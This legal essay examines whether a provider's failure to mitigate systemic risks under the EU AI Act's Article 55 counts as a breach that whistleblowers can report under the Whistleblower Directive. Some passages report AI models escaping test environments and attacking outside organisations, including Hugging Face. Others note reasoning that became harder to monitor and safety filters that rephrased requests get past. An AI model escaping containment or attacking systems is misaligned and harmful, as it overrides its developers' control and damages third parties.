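# Whether failing to mitigate systemic risks from general-purpose AI models is a reportable breach of EU law

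## What the Whistleblower Directive protects and what the AI Act requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, or Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of Union law that they learned of through their work. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered people who report infringements of the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose.

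Suppose an engineer at such a company runs tests in which a new model breaks into corporate computer networks with little human help, and the filters that should refuse such requests often fail. Her employer plans to release the model in two weeks anyway. She reports this to the authorities and loses her job. Her claim to protection depends on whether what she reported is a "breach", and at most indirectly on how dangerous the model is. EU legislators defined that term in 2019, before any AI law existed, for a list of fields that includes public procurement and animal welfare.

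### The Directive and its idea of a breach

The Directive protects whistleblowers in order to improve enforcement of Union law "in specific areas" (Article 1), since insiders often see violations that no inspector would find. The people it covers include employees, contractors' staff, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and people who have already left. They may use an internal reporting channel, which companies with 50 or more workers must set up, or go straight to a public authority. They are protected for going to the press or the public only in narrower circumstances, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. Member States must forbid all forms of retaliation, including dismissal, withheld promotion and blacklisting across an industry. If a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered a detriment, the court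 presumes that the report caused the detriment, and her employer has to prove that it had good grounds. The employer also cannot hold a confidentiality agreement against her if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. This matters a great deal in an AI company, where much of what an engineer knows is a trade secret.

A directive binds Member States, which write its rules into their own statutes. The engineer would therefore bring her case under Irish, German or French law, and a national judge would interpret that law in the light of the Directive.

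Article 5(1) of the Whistleblower Directive defines breaches as acts or omissions that either "are unlawful and relate to the Union acts and areas" within the Directive's scope or "defeat the object or the purpose of the rules" in those acts and areas. The second category covers conduct that complies with the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Both categories include omissions, such as failing to mitigate a risk. A separate definition extends reportable information to potential breaches that are very likely to occur, so the engineer's report is not premature merely because the release is still two weeks away.

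The reference to scope carries a good deal of weight, because the Directive gives no general right to report wrongdoing at work. Article 2 confines it to three groups of breaches:

- breaches of the Union acts that an annex lists by name, in ten areas that include product safety, transport, the environment, nuclear safety, public health, consumer protection, and data protection and network security;
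- breaches that affect the Union's financial interests;
- breaches relating to the internal market, with competition law, State aid and certain corporate tax arrangements as the named examples.

Member States may extend protection further under national law, but the Directive does not require this. It does not protect an employee who exposes reckless conduct that breaks no rule in these areas.

### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

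The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) deals mostly with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. A separate chapter governs the models these products are built on. In July 2026, Parliament and Council amended the Act by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the provisions that matter most to the engineer: the definitions of a general-purpose model and of systemic risk, the rules for classifying models (Article 51), the duties for the riskiest models (Article 55) and the article on whistleblowers (Article 87).

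Alongside the article's text, the *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems or applications. Large language models are the obvious example. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which is a problem for anyone whose concern is about a model still in testing.

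The duties fall on the provider. Under the current wording, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A model is placed on the market when it is first made available in the Union, meaning supplied for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. It doesn't matter where the company is based, so a developer in San Francisco that sells access to customers in Paris is a provider. A company that gives its model away as part of its business is also a provider.

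Most general-purpose models carry only basic duties. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) summarises these as documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the content used in training. Models "with systemic risk" carry heavier duties. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the many products that other companies build on the model.

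A model that gives one customer bad tax advice has a fault, but hardly a systemic risk. A much better candidate is a model that lets unskilled people break into company networks. Xinhua reported that when the Commission announced that enforcement was about to begin, it listed the risks from the most advanced models as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The engineer's concern belongs on that list.

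Under Article 51, a model belongs in the higher class if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in about twelve days. A provider may argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below it. The Commission may also change the threshold as the technology changes. For an insider at a leading developer, the classification will rarely be in doubt, but at a smaller company with a model near the threshold, it could determine whether Article 55 applies.

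Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises all this. The Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, so the two are legally the same. A recital to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 confirms that the Office has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so a national regulator in Dublin or Berlin has no power of its own to act against the model that worries the engineer. The Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, it can also require a provider to withdraw a model. Article 101 allows it to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or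 €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are considerable, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Days earlier, in July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the Union had learned of it from a company blog post. A regulator in that position depends heavily on what people inside the companies choose to tell it.

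### How Article 87 joins the two laws

A single sentence links the AI Act to the Whistleblower Directive. Article 87, which DATUREX's *Art. 87 AI Act* reproduces from the Official Journal, provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. Recital 172, in Springlex's *Recital 172 Protection of whistleblowers*, adds little beyond the reason for the provision, which is that people who report infringements of the Act should have protection under Union law.

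Article 2 of the Directive relies on a list of laws in the annex, and the AI Act is not on that list. Timing cannot explain the omission, because the Directive's consolidated text of 30 December 2024 postdates the AI Act by several months. Other recent laws are listed because they expressly amended the annex, among them the Digital Markets Act, the regulation on crypto-assets and the directive on corporate sustainability due diligence. The AI Act's title names nine older laws that it amends, and the Whistleblower Directive is not one of them. When the legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026, they still did not add it to the annex.

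A company's lawyer would probably gain little by arguing that the AI Act is missing from the Directive's annex. Article 87 does not depend on the annex. It is a binding provision in a regulation, which applies directly in every Member State. Parliament and Council adopted both laws, and they were free to extend the Directive either by amending its annex or through a provision in a later law. If the missing entry kept the AI Act outside the Directive, Article 87 would have no effect, and courts are reluctant to read a provision that way. The Commission treats infringements of the AI Act as within the Directive's scope from August 2026.

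Article 87 of the AI Act is a safer basis for treating infringements of the Act as reportable than the third group in Article 2 of the Directive, breaches relating to the internal market. An infringement of the Act seems to fit that group, because the first purpose the Act states is to improve the functioning of the internal market. But much of the product legislation listed in the Directive's annex serves the same market, and if the group covered all such legislation, listing it in the annex would be largely unnecessary.

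National law is more likely to be the weak point. In a guide for potential whistleblowers written before the August 2026 date, Koivula (Future of Life Institute) and Koch (AI Whistleblower Initiative) warned that Member States had not yet incorporated the AI Act into the statutes that implement the Directive, and that some might be late. They also cited a 2024 Commission report that found several national laws deficient in material scope and protection against retaliation. An engineer whose national statute simply copies the 2019 annex would have a strong argument for reading Article 87 into it, but she should not have to persuade a judge to do so.

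It is similarly unclear where she should send her report. National authorities run the Directive's ordinary external channels, but they have no jurisdiction over general-purpose models and would have to pass her report on. The AI Office has its own secure channel, which the European Commission says is open to people with a professional connection to providers of such models, anonymously if they wish. Koivula and Koch expected reporting to national authorities first to give the strongest protection. But under Article 6(4) of the Directive, people who report to Union bodies qualify for protection on the same conditions as people who report externally, so long as the breach falls within scope.

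Article 87 of the AI Act uses the term "infringements", whereas the Directive uses "breaches". An infringement is ordinarily a failure to comply with a provision. Article 5(1) of the Directive defines a breach more broadly, to include conduct that defeats a provision's purpose. Article 87 does not make clear whether this broader definition applies to reports under the AI Act.

### When the rules took effect

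Providers have had to comply with the rules for general-purpose models, including Article 55, since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, Article 111 gives providers until 2 August 2027, so a complaint about an older model may concern a duty that does not yet apply. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. Article 87 applies from the same date because it has no separate start date and follows the Act's general date of application. The Digital Omnibus postponed other dates but none of these.

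When the AI Office opened its reporting channel in late November 2025, insiders could use it to report failures that were already unlawful, but they did not yet have the Directive's protection against retaliation. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission made clear this protection would not automatically apply to reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026, and that confidentiality would be the main safeguard until then. If a company guessed who had reported it, the Office could not promise that the company would face any consequence for dismissing that person. The Office did promise to acknowledge reports within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether it was competent, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

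Even then, the directive protected people who reported some kinds of breach, because its annex already included the General Data Protection Regulation, the Union's directive on network security, several consumer laws and the main legislation on product safety. An employee could rely on the data protection entry if she reported that her company had trained a model on personal data it had no right to use, or on the directive on unfair commercial practices if it had misled consumers about what its chatbot could do. But these laws address the dangers of advanced models only marginally. Network security law, for example, concerns the security of an organisation's own systems, so a company whose model helps outsiders attack other people's systems may not be breaching it. The engineer with the alarming test results would have had to find a listed law that her employer was also breaking, and there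 may well have been none.

If a whistleblower reports now, the date of her report probably matters more than the date of the failure. Article 87 applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements" and does not require the infringement to be recent. A report made today about a failure in early 2026 should therefore qualify, provided the duty already bound the provider at the time. No court has yet ruled on this.

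### Three readings

The engineer can point to a duty to mitigate systemic risks, a provision that applies the Directive to infringements of the Act, and a definition of breach that covers omissions. Whether these make a failure to mitigate reportable depends on how one reads them together, and three readings are possible.

On one reading, failing to mitigate a systemic risk is an ordinary breach. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to mitigate such risks, so reporting a provider that has not done so is like reporting a factory that has ignored a safety rule. On a narrower reading, a safety concern is not in itself a breach. The Act obliges providers to assess and mitigate risks but does not fix how much risk may remain, so an engineer who thinks her employer has done too little may have only a professional disagreement to report. The widest reading relies on the Directive's definition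 of a breach, which includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. On this reading, a company that has carried out every evaluation and filed every document still commits a breach if it does so in a way that defeats that purpose.

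## The case that failing to mitigate a systemic risk is a breach

On the simplest reading of the law, an employee can report a failure to mitigate a systemic risk as a breach. Article 55(1) of the AI Act lists four things that providers of models with systemic risk "shall" do, and one of them is to mitigate those risks. In an EU regulation, "shall" creates an obligation that binds companies directly, so a provider that does not mitigate them is acting unlawfully. Article 87 applies the Whistleblower Directive to infringements of the Act, and the Directive counts omissions as breaches.

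This argument relies only on the part of the Directive's definition that covers unlawful conduct, not the part about defeating a rule's purpose. The AI Act refers to "infringements" and the Directive to "breaches", but this difference does not weaken the argument, because failing to do what an article requires is an infringement under any interpretation.

Deciding whether a particular company has failed to comply with Article 55 is harder. Some failures are easy to see, such as a missing required test, but whether a company has done enough about a known risk is a matter of judgement.

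### The four duties and how a company can fail them

Point (a) requires a provider to evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. A company that released a model without adversarial testing, or ran the tests but kept no record of them, would plainly infringe this duty. An employee might be able to show either from a release checklist. It is much harder to say whether a company has infringed the duty if it used methods its own researchers considered outdated, or gave them three days for testing when they had asked for three weeks. The "state of the art" is a real standard, but it changes quickly, and somebody would have to give evidence of what it was at the time.

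Point (b), which matters most to the engineer, requires the provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. A company has failed to assess these risks if it never considered whether its model could help attackers break into networks, and has failed to mitigate them if it concluded that the model could but released it without any safeguards. Neither case calls for much judgement, because the company has not done something the Act requires.

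The engineer's own case is less clear, because her employer ran tests and built filters, though the filters often fail. Her best argument rests on the ordinary meaning of "mitigate", which is to make a risk smaller. A filter that attackers can get past by rephrasing a request has not made the risk much smaller. If the filters stop almost nothing, her employer is in nearly the same position as the company with no safeguards. If they stop four attempts in five, her employer has mitigated the risk to some extent, and her complaint is that it should have done more. This is the weakest point in her position, because the Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

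Under point (c), providers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report this to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Suppose a hospital tells a provider that attackers used the provider's model to shut down the hospital's systems, and the provider logs the message and tells nobody. The provider has plainly failed to meet this duty if the event counts as a serious incident. It can be open to argument whether the event counts and how much delay is "undue".

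Point (d) requires providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A company would fall short if any employee could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, onto a laptop without leaving a trace. Recital 115, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists dangers for providers to consider, including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and "circumvention of safety measures". The engineer could use that last phrase to argue that filters which outsiders easily get round are also a security failure. This argument is weaker than the one from point (b), because a recital can help interpret a duty but cannot create one, and point (d) is mainly about protecting the model from attackers.

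As an example of a protected report, Koivula and Koch wrote that a provider's employee could safely report that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity protection, in violation of Article 55. Inadequacy is a matter of degree, so the provider may well have some security, and they still treat the shortfall as a violation. If weak security is reportable, weak mitigation ought to be reportable too. The comparison is imperfect because point (d), on cybersecurity, contains the word "adequate", which gives a judge a standard to apply, however loose, while point (b), on mitigation, does not. Koivula and Koch were also writing a practical guide and did not argue for their reading at length.

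The AI Office's invitation to whistleblowers is broader. On the page for the Office's reporting tool, the European Commission invites people to report "harmful practices or other violations to the AI Act". The word "other" suggests that the Commission regards these harmful practices as violations. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a page from Latvia's central bank, describes the tool as covering possible breaches of the obligations on general-purpose models, without singling out any of them. But neither page can change what the Act prohibits. The Office has good reason to invite more reports than the law protects, because it can use information about a dangerous model even if no one has broken the law. The Office could therefore welcome an employee's report and a national court could still find no breach.

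The Commission's own descriptions of Article 55 leave little doubt that mitigation is compulsory. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists "risk assessment and mitigation" among the obligations of providers of the most advanced models, alongside incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Commission's answer about its new powers, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, uses the word "must" for assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

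How the engineer words her report will matter. Koivula and Koch advise whistleblowers to stick to facts and to name the rules they believe the company is violating. The engineer could report that the company's tests on a given date showed the model breaking into networks, that the filters failed in a stated share of attempts, and that the release plan contains no further safeguard. Those facts describe an omission under Article 55(1)(b), whereas "The company is being reckless" is an opinion.

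### How the Commission can enforce the duties

The Act's enforcement provisions make it hard for a provider to argue that Article 55 only describes good practice for developers to discuss with the AI Office and cannot be infringed. Recital 169, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya lists alongside the article on fines, states that compliance with the obligations on model providers "should be enforceable", including through fines.

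Enforcement usually begins with the Commission's power to demand documents under Article 91. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because the AI Office cannot tell whether a provider is meeting its Article 55 obligations without reliable information.

If the documents are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows such an evaluation to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), the Commission may ask for the model's weights and source code, and for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the Commission's evaluators did. With that access, the AI Office could rerun the engineer's tests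 and measure how often the filters fail.

The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it has opened proceedings, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission can prevent a provider from making a model available on the market, which matters to someone whose employer plans to release one in two weeks. It needs only a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that on first examination the evidence points to one. An insider's test results could supply much of that evidence.

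A company's lawyer could argue from Article 93, which lets the Commission request corrective measures, that a provider does not owe any particular mitigation until the Commission has evaluated the model and asked for it. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties common to general-purpose models. That clause does not mention Article 55. A separate clause allows the Commission to request mitigation measures, but only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". On that reading, an employee would have nothing to report until the Commission made such a request.

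If the duty to mitigate began only with a request from the Commission, Article 55(1)(b) would add nothing to Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 101* also lists infringing "the relevant provisions of this Regulation" and failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 as separate grounds for a fine, so a provider can infringe the Act without having received a request. A likelier reason for Article 93's wording is that the Commission can check most of the duties in Articles 53 and 54 on paper, but usually has to test a model before it can tell a provider which safeguards to add.

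The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies once turnover passes €500 million, and for a company with a turnover of €20 billion the maximum is €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

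The Commission can fine only a provider that acted "intentionally or negligently". The Whistleblower Directive's definition of a breach has no such condition, so an employee may report a failure that would never lead to a fine. Her internal warnings may also help to establish negligence, because a company that has read them cannot easily claim that it had no reason to know about the failure.

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 55, but it may soon open its first cases. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. They would cover the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could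 count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would treat a poor assessment as an infringement in itself, which is what the engineer needs. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its questions, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

### What the Commission has decided under the Digital Services Act

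There are no decisions on Article 55, so the best guide to how the Commission might apply it is the Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, which governs online platforms. Articles 34 and 35 of that Act require the largest platforms and search engines to assess and mitigate the risks that arise from how people build and use their services (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining systemic risk*). The Commission enforces these duties, and by the end of 2026 it had fined two online marketplaces for failing to meet them.

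Temu's case concerned only risk assessment. The Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2025 and fined the company €200 million on 28 May 2026. Temu had produced a risk assessment, but the Commission found it inadequate. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own site. It had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods, and it had not properly examined how its recommendation systems and influencer promotions could spread them. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site, and a very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests.

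The AliExpress decision is closer to the engineer's problem because it also covers mitigation. In June 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that AliExpress was failing to assess and mitigate the risk of illegal products, though it accepted binding commitments from the company on several other matters. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* reproduces the reasons. In the Commission's view, AliExpress ignored the limited resources of its moderation systems when it estimated the risk, did not properly enforce its penalties against traders who repeatedly posted illegal content, and had systemic failures in its moderation that such traders could exploit.

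On 20 July 2026 the Commission confirmed both failures and fined AliExpress €550 million. The company had not taken effective measures to reduce the risk, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Retail Insight Network reports that counterfeit goods, dangerous toys and unsafe cosmetics stayed on the site for weeks after people had flagged them, and that AliExpress relied on a single quantitative measure, which did not show how well its systems kept banned goods from reappearing in modified forms. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by measuring how often its model refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests without checking what happens when users reword them.

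The Commission found that AliExpress had committed an infringement because its mitigation measures did not work well enough. AliExpress told the Associated Press that the fine was disproportionate and that the company had "invested substantial resources in risk assessment and mitigation" (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). If the Commission took the same approach to Article 55, the engineer's employer could not answer her report just by pointing out that it had built filters.

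Later cases follow the same pattern, although the Commission has not yet reached final decisions in them. In February 2026 it preliminarily found TikTok in breach over design features such as infinite scroll. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. On 3 December it preliminarily found Meta in breach over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. An insider at an AI company might recognise this situation if the same danger appears in every internal report and the safeguards do not improve from one model to the next.

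### How far the comparison carries

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both require companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, put the Commission in charge, and allow it to fine companies for intentional or negligent infringements. The Digital Services Act cases show that the Commission is willing to find an infringement where an assessment is poor or a safeguard ineffective, not just where either is missing. The cases do not directly address whistleblowing, but the first test under the Whistleblower Directive is whether conduct is unlawful, and a finding that a company has infringed a regulation meets that test.

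Article 35 of the Digital Services Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures, and the Commission used the same three adjectives against Meta. Article 55 of the AI Act has only the verb "mitigate", so a judge would have to infer a standard, most likely one close to that of Article 35. A provider could argue that the legislators left out any standard of effectiveness, so almost any genuine measure will do. The engineer could answer that "reasonable" and "proportionate" also protect companies, so a duty without them is if anything stricter. Neither argument is entirely convincing, because it is hard to see how a measure with no effect could mitigate a risk, and a court would probably consider proportionality anyway, as a general principle of Union law.

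The decisions also show only how the Commission reads the Digital Services Act. AliExpress plans to appeal, according to DW, and the Union's courts may read the duty to mitigate more narrowly. The Commission also took 28 months to fine AliExpress after opening its investigation in March 2024. If an AI case took as long, an engineer who lost her job today could be in a national labour court well before the Commission had decided anything about her employer's model.

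The largest difference is in the evidence. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act turns systemic risk into "a flexible yet uncertain legal category". The Commission had a clearer standard to apply to the marketplaces, because other laws already determined which products were illegal. It could count the chargers that failed a safety test. The engineer can show how often the model broke into a network and how often the filters let a request through, but no law sets the rate at which either becomes unlawful.

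## The case that a safety concern is not in itself a breach

The Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches, and its definition of a breach does not mention danger. On the narrow reading, this excludes many of the reports that AI safety staff would most want to make, because a model can be dangerous even when its provider complies with every duty in the AI Act. The Directive would not cover an employee who reported only the danger in such a case.

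The Directive does mention danger in its rule on going to the press, but even there an employee must first have a breach to report. The legislators clearly had public danger in mind when they wrote that rule in 2019, and they could have protected reports of danger in their own right. Instead, they tied protection to particular areas of law.

Employers have a practical reason to favour this reading. Safety researchers often disagree with their managers about risk, because that is a large part of their job. If every disagreement counted as information about a breach, any researcher who was overruled could send confidential test results to a regulator, and the company could do little about it.

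### Dangerous products and compliant companies

The AI Act distinguishes danger from non-compliance. Under Article 82 of the Act, a national authority may find that a high-risk AI system "complies with this Regulation" and "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must then order the company to deal with the risk. An employee who had warned about such a system earlier would have been right about the danger but, on the narrow reading, would have had no breach to report.

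Article 82 does not apply to general-purpose models, but the rules for models contain something similar. Under Article 90, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, a panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office may send it an alert if the panel suspects that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", whether or not it suspects an infringement. The European Commission can likewise request mitigation under Article 93 without finding that the provider has broken a rule. The Act therefore provides ways to address a risk without a breach, but it gives those powers to officials and appointed experts.

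Article 93 is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. A recital to the EU AI Act (2024) lists requests for risk mitigation among the means of enforcing providers' obligations. The legislators seem to have expected that a provider who received such a request would usually be failing to meet those obligations. If so, a serious unmitigated risk would tend to coincide with an infringement.

Even actual harm does not prove an infringement. Under the European Commission's *Recital 115*, a model may cause a serious incident "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks", and the provider must then track and report the incident. If a provider can comply with the Act and still have a serious incident, an employee who predicts one has not shown that the provider is failing to comply.

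### Conduct or result

Lawyers in several European countries distinguish between a duty of conduct and a duty of result. A surgeon has a duty of conduct, which means she must operate with proper care but does not have to guarantee the patient's recovery. A haulier who agrees to deliver a crate to Lyon has a duty of result, so careful driving is no defence if the crate never arrives.

If Article 55(1)(b) imposed a duty of result, an insider would only have to show that a systemic risk remained. If it imposes a duty of conduct, she has to show that her employer did too little about the risk, which requires some idea of what the employer should have done.

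The wording favours a duty of conduct, because mitigating a risk does not mean removing it. The EU's Court of Justice drew the same distinction in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). In 2019 hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and published personal data, affecting more than six million people. One of them sued, and the Bulgarian court asked whether the break-in alone could show that the agency's security was inadequate. The Court of Justice held that it could not, because the General Data Protection Regulation set up a system for managing risk and "in no way purports to eliminate the risks" of a data breach. The Court also inferred from a recital requiring measures to "mitigate" those risks that the legislators had not thought it possible to eliminate them.

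Recital 114 of the AI Act also supports the view that a safety concern is not in itself a breach. Under the recital, providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, for example by adopting risk-management policies, monitoring the model once it is on the market, taking "appropriate measures" throughout its lifecycle and cooperating with other companies in the value chain. A provider can do all of these things and still have a risky model.

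Article 55(1)(b) also covers "possible" systemic risks, and no company could remove every possible risk from a model that millions of people use for their own purposes. The examples in the EU AI Act's *Recital 110* range from major accidents and weapons development to the spread of false content, and the list is explicitly open-ended. The recital also names influences on these risks that are partly outside the provider's control, such as misuse and the possibility that others will remove a model's guardrails. A duty to eliminate all these risks would amount to a ban on releasing advanced models, but the Act plainly allows companies to release them.

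The same word also helps insiders because a provider has to assess a risk before anyone has proved that it is real. Saying that there is no evidence the model can do something is a poor answer if the provider has not looked for any.

The phrase "at Union level" limits the duty, because an insider has to connect the failure she saw to large-scale harm. Recital 110 suggests that the scale need not be continental, since it includes a chain reaction that "could affect up to an entire city". The engineer whose model breaks into corporate networks should easily meet this requirement if the company plans to sell access across Europe.

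Together, the text and the recitals strongly support interpreting the obligation as a duty of conduct. This somewhat weakens the simple argument that an unmitigated risk is a breach, because the engineer has to show what is wrong with her employer's response as well as how dangerous the model is.

### How much mitigation is enough

The AI Act sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain after mitigation, and Article 55(1)(b) sets no qualitative standard either. The phrase "state of the art" appears in point (a), which covers how to evaluate a model, but not in point (b).

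A company's lawyer would argue that the legislators chose to hold providers to the best current practice only for testing, and that a company that uses modern tests may therefore decide for itself what to do about the results.

The rules for high-risk AI systems go further. Under Article 9(5), the provider must be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* compares this to the safety engineering principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company following that principle keeps adding safeguards until the burden of the next one would grossly outweigh its benefit. Teichmann notes that even for these systems the Act gives no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, so standards bodies and regulators will have to work them out.

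Article 55 has no equivalent of Article 9(5), probably because legislators in 2024 did not know what good mitigation for general-purpose models would look like and expected the answer to change. It is less likely that they wanted to leave providers more freedom, since it would be strange for the Act to hold a tool for sorting job applications to a stricter standard than a model that can attack corporate networks.

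Two competent people can disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate without either of them describing an infringement. Suppose an engineer's filters stop four dangerous requests in five. Her manager considers this a large reduction in risk, but she points out that attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of success, someone who makes ten attempts will get through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The manager replies that the company suspends accounts after the third blocked request, and the engineer replies that attackers can open new ones. They agree on the failure rate but disagree about whether the company should release the model, and Article 55 does not settle that question.

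Real decisions contain similar judgements. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes two from OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task during testing, the testers could not tell whether it was unable or unwilling to do it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which makes it less likely to miss a dangerous ability but more likely to find one that isn't there. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, treating its alignment (roughly, how well it shares its developer's aims) as the main safeguard.

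An OpenAI employee could reasonably have thought the second decision reckless. Martino Lena argues that better science alone will not settle such disputes, because they depend partly on values, such as which kind of error a company should prefer. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life at which these choices arise and have providers disclose what they decided. If disclosure became compulsory, it would also help insiders, because it is far easier to show that a company concealed a decision than that it made the wrong one.

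### The argument from legal certainty

Companies could also argue from legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to tell what the law requires of them. In *Vandemoortele v Commission*, a supplier objected that the Commission had withheld part of its payment because of late delivery. The CJEU repeated its rule that even a non-criminal penalty must rest on "a clear and unambiguous legal basis". Fines for infringing Article 55 are such penalties. Companies could say that if nobody can tell in advance whether a filter that stops four requests in five is lawful, a court should confine the duty to obvious failures, such as releasing a model with no safeguards.

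This argument has some force, but the Court of Justice has often accepted open-ended rules that carry penalties. *Case law of the CJEU on the Rule of Law* (Diaz Abad, 2023) quotes the Court's position that courts may clarify criminal liability case by case, provided that the result was "reasonably foreseeable" when the person acted. *Case C-590/24* concerned a national law that made a lack of impartiality a criminal offence without giving full criteria for judging it. The Court accepted that such a law could stand if the people it applied to could work out what would make them liable from its wording and the courts' ordinary methods of interpretation. A developer with its own safety department should find it easier than most to foresee that filters which stop almost nothing will not satisfy a duty to mitigate. Its complaint would be stronger if the Commission fined it for falling slightly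 below an unannounced standard.

Legal certainty also matters less in the engineer's case than in a case about a fine, because she is asking a labour court to protect her from retaliation, not to penalise her employer for infringing Article 55. The argument is still relevant, since an infringement should mean the same thing in both proceedings. But the uncertainty also puts her job at risk, because if her employer cannot tell what Article 55 requires, she can hardly tell from test results whether it has been infringed.

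### Laws that protect reports of danger

Some American laws avoid the problem by protecting reports of danger directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the developers of the most advanced models. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's actions pose a "specific and substantial danger to public health or safety" through a catastrophic risk. They do not have to identify a rule the company has broken.

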